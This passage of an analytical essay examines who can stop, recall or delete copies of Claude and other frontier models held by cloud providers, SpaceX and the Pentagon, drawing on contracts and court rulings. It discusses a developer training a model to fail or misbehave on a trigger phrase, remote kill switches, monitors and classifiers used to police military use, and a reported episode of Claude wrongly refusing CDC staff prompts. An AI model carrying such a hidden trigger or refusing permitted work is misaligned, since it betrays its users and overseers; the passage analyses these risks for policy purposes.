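| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only for a material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | 2033 | Only for a material breach that Microsoft fails to put right |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Largely cancellable on 90 days' notice |
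| Lambda | $41.3 billion | 2034 | Either side may cancel a $34.9 billion part |

Between the October filing and the November 10 amendment, Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose by $6.8 billion and its minimum commitment to Microsoft by $2.3 billion, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*, a Brazilian news report. The right to cancel the large contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, arose because Lambda had not secured a site in time. The exit terms for Google and Microsoft come from the September draft, and Anthropic may have revised them since. Anthropic's contractual obligations totaled $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

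Suppose Anthropic finds a dangerous flaw in a model and asks Amazon to erase every copy on Bedrock. Amazon is willing to stop serving the model but wants to keep the file, perhaps to compare it with a corrected version. Anthropic could threaten to take its business elsewhere, but it would still have to pay Amazon any shortfall on the $110 billion it promised to spend, about $11 billion a year. It would also struggle to find the capacity elsewhere, since it says demand for Claude consistently exceeds its computing power.

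Much then depends on whether the two companies linked their contracts. If keeping the weights counted as a material breach of the computing agreement, Anthropic could escape the whole $110 billion, and Amazon would surely delete the weights rather than lose a customer of that size. If the contracts aren't linked, a breach of the hosting contract doesn't affect the computing agreement. Big companies often negotiate a clause that links contracts in this way, called a cross-default clause, but the published accounts of the Amazon agreement don't mention one.

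Google has another kind of leverage. Rijo found that its financing agreement lets it tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue targets. Withdrawing a popular model would cut Anthropic's revenue, which might cost it some of that funding. Anthropic has blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing one.

The cloud companies also depend on Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and built a data-centre campus, Rainier, for its models. Those investments would lose value if Claude leaked, or if a copy that Anthropic had asked Amazon to delete went on to cause harm. Amazon also wants the next model, which Anthropic can withhold unless the hosting contract requires it to deliver new ones. A cloud company that refused a reasonable deletion request would therefore risk losing access to future models.

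Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) argues that the suppliers have the advantage because they hold contracts that Anthropic can't cancel. That fairly describes who bears the financial risk. On deletion, I think the balance is closer to even, because a cloud company loses almost nothing by agreeing to erase one old model. Deletion would be harder to secure for a current model that earns both sides money, or in a dispute where Amazon suspects that Anthropic's safety concern is a pretext.

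### The capacity rented from SpaceX

Anthropic also rents computing power from a direct competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed several agreements to use SpaceX's Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The agreements could total $120.5 billion by 2029. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the agreed computing power, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

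*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, gives the terms of the first agreement from the prospectus SpaceX filed for its own listing earlier in the year. The agreement is for $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two groups of data centres through May 2029, and either side can cancel it. Reuters reports that the September draft of Anthropic's prospectus described the arrangement as "largely cancelable" on 90 days' notice. That means some part of it isn't, but the reports don't identify which part.

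The short notice period makes it easier for Anthropic to leave SpaceX. Leaving would cost about $9.3 billion if Anthropic kept paying the full rate through the notice period, compared with $110 billion for leaving Amazon. But SpaceX, a rival, could presumably give notice too, and Anthropic would then have three months to replace a large block of chips when it is already short of them.

Anthropic rents these machines for its own work and SpaceX isn't reported to sell Claude, so Anthropic most likely runs the software and could delete the weights itself. At the end of the agreement, it would stop its programs, wipe the storage or destroy its decryption keys, and return the machines. Ninety days is ample time for this.

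A sudden lock-out would be harder to manage. If SpaceX cut off physical and network access at the same time, Anthropic couldn't delete the weights. Encryption would make the stored weights unreadable once the machines lost power, provided Anthropic kept the only key somewhere else. But a machine that is still running has already decrypted its weights, and SpaceX would control the building.

### Could the clouds' own staff take the weights?

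Critics raised the same worry about the older cloud partners before the SpaceX agreements. In late 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI risk, argued there that Anthropic was probably failing to meet its own security commitments.

Those commitments were in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic has since replaced the version that Habryka was criticising. In that version, Anthropic promised to protect the weights of its most capable models against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. For models on a partner's systems, it had to document how they would meet the same criteria, even if the partner's safeguards were different. This clause was about theft and did not require the partner to delete the weights at the end of a contract.

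Habryka argued, roughly, that weights can't be safer than the machines that store them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own the machines, and some of their employees have physical or administrative access. He reasoned that an espionage team inside one of those companies would count as a corporate espionage team, which Anthropic had promised to withstand. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic could.

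Jason Clinton, a senior security executive at Anthropic, replied on the forum that the company applied the same protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He added that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

The reply denies the conclusion without showing which step in the argument is wrong. The policy's text supported a better answer, because it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers Anthropic promised to stop, and an engineer with long-standing access to Amazon's servers looks a lot like an insider. If the exclusion covers a cloud company's staff, Anthropic kept its promise, but the promise was weaker than many readers supposed. If it covers only Anthropic's own employees, Habryka's argument is mostly right.

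The practical question stays open on either reading, because confidential computing doesn't fully protect the weights from someone who can get at the chip. Amazon, Google and Anthropic may have stronger controls that they keep quiet about for good reasons. Outsiders can't check whether they do, and companies with poor controls would have the same reason to keep quiet.

A copy could survive even if the cloud company acts in good faith. A single dishonest employee could copy a file before Amazon deletes it in full compliance with its contract, without anyone else at the company knowing.

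### Retired models and preserved weights

Anthropic regularly retires older Claude models, but its cloud partners can continue to offer them after that. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own service on October 28, 2025, while Amazon scheduled the model's removal from Bedrock for March 1, 2026, about four months later.

There may be an innocent reason for the gap. Companies that build products on a particular model need time to test a replacement, and Amazon's customers tend to be large and slow to switch. Anthropic could presumably have insisted on an earlier date if it had thought the model dangerous. Still, the gap shows that a partner's service doesn't automatically stop when the developer retires a model.

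A model stops answering requests on its retirement date, but its weights are not necessarily deleted. Amazon could erase them that night or keep them on a backup for years, and customers would notice no difference.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released, and to doing so for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the possible welfare of the models and the wish not to close off options irreversibly. The promise covers only Anthropic's own copies and doesn't require Amazon or Google to keep or delete theirs.

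The two policies are reasonably compatible. Anthropic keeps the original weights, so it loses nothing when a partner deletes its copy, and it could send the weights again if a customer needed the old model. A partner therefore can't easily justify keeping a retired Claude model as a backup.

### The export controls of June 2026

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 tested how a developer would deal with copies in other countries, but judging by its published terms, the order avoided the problem.

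As Anthropic described it, whether the order applied depended on who was using the model. It covered a French engineer working at Anthropic in San Francisco but not an American customer in Paris. Once Anthropic and AWS had cut off access, the unused weights could stay on servers in Europe or Asia without anyone breaking the order.

A stricter reading of "access" would have covered the copies of the weights. Amazon employees in other countries maintain the machines there, and some may be able to open the files stored on them. American export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. If "access" included the ability to read the weights, Anthropic and Amazon would have had to lock those employees out, or move or erase the files. The published accounts don't mention either company doing so.

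An earlier American rule applied to the weights themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced that companies would need a licence to send abroad the closed weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, it said it would rescind the rule. The rule would have governed each delivery of such weights to a foreign data centre, which is a more natural point of control than a customer's nationality.

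The suspension was also short. Around June 16, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that he expected Anthropic and the government to make up within 48 hours "and then in six weeks it'll happen again". Anthropic's own customers only got Fable 5 back on July 1, after 19 days. Nobody had much reason to erase the weights for a halt of that length, but erasing them would have been easy to undo. Anthropic had the originals and could have sent the weights to each region again in less than an hour over a fast connection, so a government that wanted the foreign copies gone could have asked for their deletion as well.

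## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

Anthropic was able to shut off two models within an evening in June 2026 because it ran some of the copies itself and could ask Amazon to close off the rest. The Pentagon's copies of Claude were on closed military networks. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of being able to sabotage the model from outside, and Anthropic told a federal court that it had no way to reach those copies. Both sides had to give judges evidence, so more is public about who controlled these copies than about who controlled the ones on commercial clouds.

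### How Claude got there

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). (The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War.) In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version that Anthropic built for national security customers and trained to handle classified documents, which an ordinary Claude model may refuse to work with.

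The Pentagon got these models through other companies, which the court papers call "partner platforms" and mostly don't name. One was Palantir, a data-analysis company that runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for sorting intelligence. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that they would offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. The weights were therefore most likely on the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for classified work, though Anthropic's court brief doesn't identify the host.

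In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement directly with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department. By then Claude Gov had been running on partners' platforms for four months. If the partners held the weights under their own contracts, cancelling this agreement would not have ended their right to hold them.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest official account of these arrangements. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has weaker safeguards. A monitor gives each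 prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything or change the model's behavior.

The usage policy was looser too. By January 2026 it let the Pentagon's partners use Claude for offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human involvement. Judge Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

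None of this troubled the Pentagon at first. The two prohibitions were in force when its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### The dispute

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

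Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where an error could kill soldiers or civilians. On surveillance, it worried that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with large amounts of information about Americans, so a use might be lawful but still dangerous.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting any such limit. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, exchanged drafts by email from December to early March. Amodei offered more than once to help take Claude off the Pentagon's systems if the Pentagon preferred another supplier.

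When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

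Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In the same announcement, he told the company to keep serving the military for up to six months.

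The formal designation, dated March 3, reached Anthropic on March 4. Michael emailed Amodei about the draft terms that day and wrote "I think we are very close here", but the talks failed. On March 6 a memorandum required all parts of the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's products and to remove the company from approved product and vendor lists within 180 days, which would have been September 2. The Pentagon also cancelled the $200 million agreement, and OpenAI struck a deal to supply the military, according to the Associated Press (2026). Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models while the Pentagon moved to other developers.

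A supply chain designation limits what the Pentagon may buy. According to Anthropic, it lets the Secretary exclude a company from contracts, declare it ineligible for new ones, or keep it out of subcontracts. None of these powers covers software the government already has. The day after the letter arrived, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. If so, Palantir could have kept using Claude for all its clients other than the Pentagon.

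### What Anthropic said it could not do

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. One case went to Judge Lin in San Francisco. The other went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as the law behind the designation in that case requires.

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, but it sped up the schedule and asked both sides to explain how Claude operates once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic answered on April 22 in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which quotes evidence from the company's appendix on each way a developer might control a model remotely.

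Once a model is inside a secure government enclave, such as a Pentagon system, Anthropic has "no ability to access, alter, or shut it down".

By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon's copies of Claude have "no back door or remote kill switch" and don't depend on anything similar. A developer could build such a control, like the daily key in the invented case of Alder and Birch.

A deployed model is "static", meaning it doesn't change or degrade on its own. Anthropic says it can't push "undisclosed or unsanctioned changes" to the model, which leaves room for changes the Pentagon knows about and approves. Anthropic would presumably send a new version through a partner, and the Pentagon would test it before loading it. Each update adds a copy, and the old file remains until somebody inside the network erases it.

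Anthropic can't run or inspect the programs that monitor Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. It therefore can't enforce its usage policy there.

Some Anthropic engineers have security clearances and might work on a deployed model. Only the Pentagon can give them access, and they work under its supervision.

The Pentagon runs its own testing, evaluation and approval process before it deploys a model, and it can directly test any aspect of the model's behaviour. Anthropic says that "as a practical matter" it can influence how the model operates only before that deployment.

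These statements are credible, although they helped Anthropic's case and so call for some caution. A closed network keeps out the developer along with everybody else, and over the summer the government's lawyers stopped disputing the main point. The brief covers only Anthropic's own powers, since Anthropic had no reason to discuss anyone else's. Palantir or the cloud operator may well be able to stop or replace the model, because somebody has to maintain the machines.

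### What the Pentagon said Anthropic could do

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic's contract terms were an attempt to gain "an operational veto" over military operations. He wrote that Anthropic might use privileged access and backdoors to disable Claude or secretly alter it, even during a war. He cited the company's hostility in negotiations and its statements to the press as evidence of motive.

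Michael later filed a declaration with the D.C. Circuit that distinguished what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery from what it could do before.

The Pentagon's arguments about the period after delivery were weak. Michael pointed to Anthropic's cleared engineers, but they have only the access the Pentagon gives them, and the Pentagon could revoke it at any time. He also raised "drift", the worry that a model's behaviour changes over time. Customers of an online service do notice such changes, often because the developer has replaced the model, but a model file on a closed network stays the same until someone there replaces it.

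The argument about changes before delivery is stronger. Anthropic trains the model, so it could in principle train Claude to fail at certain tasks, or to behave badly when a particular phrase appears in its input. Government testing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and nobody can yet tell from a model's weights what it was trained to do.

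Anthropic replied that the same is true of every large language model, including those the Pentagon was buying to replace Claude. It added that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly instead of arguing in public. The government also told the San Francisco court that it would not have acted against Anthropic if the company had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause. I find this the most damaging point against the Pentagon's theory, because accepting the clause would not have removed any hidden flaw from Claude's weights.

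The government also argued in a court filing that there was a risk that Anthropic could manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing on May 19, Judge Karen Henderson said she did "not see any evidence of maliciousness" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

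### Two courts, two results

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. The two courts were reviewing designations under different laws, so both rulings can stand, although the courts disagree about the Pentagon's motives.

| | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law specific to the Pentagon | The Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
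| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's control of deployed models | It has no backdoor access, and the government no longer says otherwise | The majority worried about "overly constrained" models that shut down |
| Later steps | The government had appealed an earlier injunction in the case | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

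Judge Lin wrote that the government had "backed away from the thrust of" its risk assessment, which had assumed that Anthropic could access its models after the Pentagon deployed them. She found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access", and recorded the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only the Pentagon's claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic, which she held did not justify the penalties. Anthropic won its free speech and due process claims, and its claim that the designation broke the procurement law. It lost its separation of powers argument and its claims against some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps.

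Judge Lin's ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It did not return Claude to the Pentagon, and Anthropic had not asked for that. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. When she first suspended the government's measures in March, Lin (2026) had already specified that her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to another developer.

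In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority thought it reasonable to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow its products in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority also found that the Secretary had not exceeded his powers, since he was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology. Judge Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the legal definition.

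In the passage Reuters quotes, Katsas doesn't say that anyone at Anthropic could remotely turn off Claude on a Pentagon network. A model could shut down because it is "overly constrained" without any outside signal, if its training had taught it to refuse. Something milder happened in 2025 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some staff prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. So the two courts can agree that Anthropic has no remote control of Claude and still disagree about how much its influence during training should count against the company.

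If the majority was worried that Claude might refuse an order, removing Anthropic's two prohibitions from the contract wouldn't have made that any less likely, because the software on the Pentagon's network did not enforce them. The Pentagon could have dealt with the risk of refusal by testing the model on the tasks it cared about, as it already did before deployment, and by keeping a second model ready.

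Both disputes may continue. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In California, the government appealed Judge Lin's March injunction in early April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. It isn't clear whether the government has also appealed her August ruling.

### The Pentagon stops using Claude

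Hegseth's six-month period ended on August 27, the day of Judge Lin's ruling, with Claude still in use. Vincent (2026) reported on September 11, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that officials had fast-tracked the move of classified work to other models.

In early October, a spokesperson told the trade publication MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain*). The Pentagon was by then about a month late and did not explain why.

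People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and to support operations against Iran. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish report on the BBC's story, Claude was part of Maven, where analysts review satellite images and drone footage. Maven passed data to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and write one-page reports for senior officers.

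This helps explain the delay. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that deep integration with Maven made Claude hard to remove quickly. To replace a model inside such a system, engineers have to adapt the instructions they wrote for the old model, check that the rest of the system can read the new one's answers, and test it on the same tasks. In this case they would have been doing so while the United States was at war with Iran.

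One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff had used Claude tools, including Mythos models, throughout the dispute. Mythos was still new in August, when Judge Lin noted that the government was discussing it with Anthropic. The source may have been describing an unclassified system. But if the source was right and staff used Mythos on a classified network, somebody probably delivered new weights to that network after the designation. The number of copies could then have grown during a phase-out meant to end their use.

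### Has anybody deleted the copies?

The Pentagon has said that it stopped using Claude. Neither its published statement nor the press accounts of it mention deleting the weights, and Anthropic declined to comment to the BBC. I have also seen no claim by Palantir or Amazon that the weights were deleted, and no certificate of destruction.

Taking a model out of service involves several steps, and a holder can stop after any of them:

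1. Engineers send Maven's requests to a different model. Nobody is then using Claude, although it may still be running.
2. They shut down the programs that serve Claude. This clears the weights from the chips' memory but not from storage.
3. They delete the stored file and its backups on every machine that has one.
4. They overwrite or destroy the storage, or destroy the encryption keys if the copies were encrypted.

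The spokesperson's statement would be true after the first step. The Clearinghouse writes that the Pentagon "began removing Claude from its systems" after the designation. That may include the second or third step, but the Clearinghouse gives no detail. According to Anthropic, the March 6 memorandum ordered an end to use and the removal of Anthropic from approved lists. An official could obey both instructions without deleting any files.

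Several parties could have reasons to keep the weights. The two court rulings leave agencies outside the Pentagon free to use Claude, so a partner that serves both the Pentagon and, say, the CIA from one classified cloud might still need its copy for the CIA. Parties to a lawsuit normally have to preserve relevant evidence, so while the lawsuits are ongoing, a lawyer might advise the Pentagon not to erase a model whose behaviour is part of the case. The Pentagon might also expect to want Claude again, since Trump met Amodei twice at the White House in the week before the Pentagon's announcement.

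Deletion is less urgent here than it would be for a copy on an office server, because a closed military network is harder for a thief to reach than the places where most copies of Claude are kept. The main risk to Anthropic is the Pentagon itself, which has the chips to run the model and now has no agreement with Anthropic limiting how it does so. Anthropic has publicly complained about the designation, but I know of no public request by the company to have its weights erased.

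It would also be hard to check that the weights had been deleted. Anthropic has staff with the right clearances, but they could inspect a classified system only if the Pentagon let them in. A deletion certificate from Palantir or Amazon would cover the machines that company manages but might not cover a backup the military had made. Unless the partner contracts give Anthropic a right to inspect, it would have to take the Pentagon's word.

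### What each side could have forced

The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal for its own reasons, and Anthropic could not have prevented it. Both courts accepted that the government may choose its suppliers, and Anthropic never argued otherwise. Even if Anthropic had won completely in the D.C. Circuit, the court would have cancelled the designation but not returned Claude to military servers.

Anthropic could not have forced the removal either. If it had discovered in April 2026 that Claude Gov sometimes invented details when summarising drone footage, and had wanted the Pentagon to stop using it that day, it could have warned Michael's office, offered a corrected version and withdrawn any engineers who were helping. According to its own evidence, it could not have stopped the model, and it would not have known whether analysts were still using it. The Pentagon might well have listened, since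 it has no interest in false reports about targets, but the decision would have been up to the Pentagon and its partners.

The same would hold if the Pentagon broke the usage policy. If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans in 2025, Anthropic would have had grounds for complaint under its contract but probably no way of finding out. Judge Lin's finding on access cleared Anthropic of the charge that it could sabotage the military, but it also established that the two prohibitions for which Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business depended entirely on the Pentagon's willingness to follow them.

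Anthropic had some influence over future models, because a static model falls behind as rivals improve and the Pentagon can't get a better Claude without a new delivery. That influence shrank when the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, xAI and OpenAI during the dispute. Two people told the BBC that by October parts of the military were using OpenAI's tools more widely than before.

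## Other developers' models on classified networks and at national laboratories

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, hours after Anthropic's deadline ran out, and claimed to have avoided the weakness in Anthropic's position. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, says that other developers had "relied primarily on usage policies" in national security work, which is a fair description of Claude Gov.

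### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's model runs only in cloud data centres, not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that this prevents the Pentagon from using the model to power fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. The restriction would also make a recall easier, since there would be far fewer copies to find in a few data centres than if every vehicle carried one.

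OpenAI also runs the software that checks how people use the model, which it calls the safety stack. This includes classifiers, programs that judge whether a request or an answer breaks a rule. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack. It can update the classifiers and use them to check for itself that the Pentagon respects OpenAI's three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the model, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop", a phrase OpenAI doesn't define.

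The contract supports part of this account. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They include an amendment dated February 27, under which OpenAI places engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands, to help staff set up and use the system. Any power to stop the model would naturally appear in the section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out that entire section.

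OpenAI wrote that it could end the agreement if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". It quoted several clauses about use but none about terminating the agreement or returning or deleting the model.

Ending the agreement on that ground requires a breach, and the quoted clauses give the Pentagon wide latitude. It may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control, so the Pentagon could hardly break it without also violating one of those. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* notes that the principle Altman announced, "human responsibility for the use of force", is similarly loose. Anthropic had asked for human oversight, which must happen before a weapon fires, whereas a commander can take responsibility afterwards.

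OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change couldn't widen what the Pentagon may do. The quoted text gives a date for one weapons directive, January 25, 2023, but elsewhere it refers to "applicable law" without a date, which a government lawyer could read as the law at the time of use.

On March 2 OpenAI announced an amendment that makes one kind of breach easier to identify. It bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon accepts that this includes tracking people with purchased personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. By July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) was asking Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms had changed again since February.

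### Why the ability to stop a model depends on who is inside the network

A developer that runs its own service can stop the model by shutting down the program that every request passes through. On an air-gapped network, which has no internet connection, that program runs inside the network and the developer cannot send it commands, as Anthropic found with Claude.

OpenAI's arrangement falls between the two. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has its own software and cleared staff inside the network. Its use of a cloud matters less, because a cloud for classified work can be just as closed to outsiders, and Claude probably ran on one too.

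Suppose OpenAI's classifiers flag that analysts are using the model to track American protesters, and a cleared employee sees the flags. OpenAI could update the classifiers to block those requests or all requests. Blocking all requests would stop the model for everyone if it can answer only through the safety stack. But the Pentagon could withdraw the employee's access and ask whoever runs the machines to connect analysts directly to the model. Whether that worked would depend on whether the model can start without OpenAI's software or a key that OpenAI holds, which OpenAI doesn't explain in its statement.

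OpenAI can therefore probably stop a use of its models if the Pentagon agrees, but may only be able to delay one that the Pentagon insists on. Its clearer advantage over Anthropic is that it can find out more about how the military uses its models. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept. An OpenAI researcher with access to the safety stack might know the answer to a similar question about OpenAI's models, though secrecy rules could stop them from telling anyone outside.

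This all depends on OpenAI's own account, which it published to defend the deal, whereas Anthropic's account of its position stood up in court.

OpenAI doesn't name the cloud company that stores the weights. OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, which cites The New York Times. The most likely alternative is Microsoft, OpenAI's host for years. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, and in May it made its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks. If Microsoft stores the weights, it might be able to keep supplying an OpenAI model after OpenAI ended its Pentagon agreement, unless the licence excludes military customers.

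A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. This restriction works without anyone from the developer present, because the refusals are part of how every copy of the weights behaves. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final agreement doesn't contain it.

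The evidence on that point conflicts. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. But a separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of the contract with the same version number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon investigated. OpenAI's explanation is plausible because an agency can easily release the wrong file, but the government could settle the question by releasing the right one.

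### What Google, xAI and the others agreed to

Anthropic's competitors accepted some form of the "any lawful use" provision that Hegseth had ordered in January. xAI reached a deal for classified systems in February, while Anthropic was still negotiating. Google's agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story published by Hiru News, *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*.

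On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The companies' technology would go onto networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for cloud systems that handle classified information. The department described the permitted use as "lawful operational use".

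Of the eight companies, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA supply the Pentagon with models, while Amazon and Microsoft supply computing infrastructure, according to Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*. Google's weights could therefore end up on Amazon's machines inside a military network, and Google would then have to deal with both Amazon and the Pentagon to have them deleted. Deletion would matter less for Reflection, a start-up that DW describes as making open-source AI, if it publishes its weights. Warren wrote that Reflection had yet to release a model.

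The public statements about these agreements contain no terms on withdrawing a model or deleting its weights. Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard, and asked for the full text by July 20. Her other questions covered surveillance, autonomous weapons, testing and the choice of companies, but not what happens to a model when an agreement ends.

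The released contract papers don't settle whether these developers could have their models deleted. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI with the same ceiling as Anthropic's. The Intercept reports that under these contracts the companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models, brief it on future developments, and run simulated crises with its staff. In return they may receive test datasets and briefings on military operations. The Intercept doesn't mention a duty to return or delete a model, but it was mainly reporting on weapons and surveillance, and the government had redacted much of the text.

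The Google and xAI papers have no "System Oversight" section like the one in OpenAI's contract, but this doesn't show that those companies accepted less control. OpenAI's section came in the amendment that covered classified networks, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for Google's and xAI's classified-network contracts.

An "any lawful use" clause weakens a developer's position whatever else the contract contains, because it removes most of the reasons for ending the licence. Google couldn't claim a breach over a lawful use it objected to. It might never learn of a use it would consider unlawful, and if it did, the Pentagon's lawyers would already have judged that use lawful. To end the licence, Google would need another term, such as a fixed end date or a right to withdraw a faulty model, and the public doesn't know whether the contract has one.

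### The copy of o3 at Los Alamos

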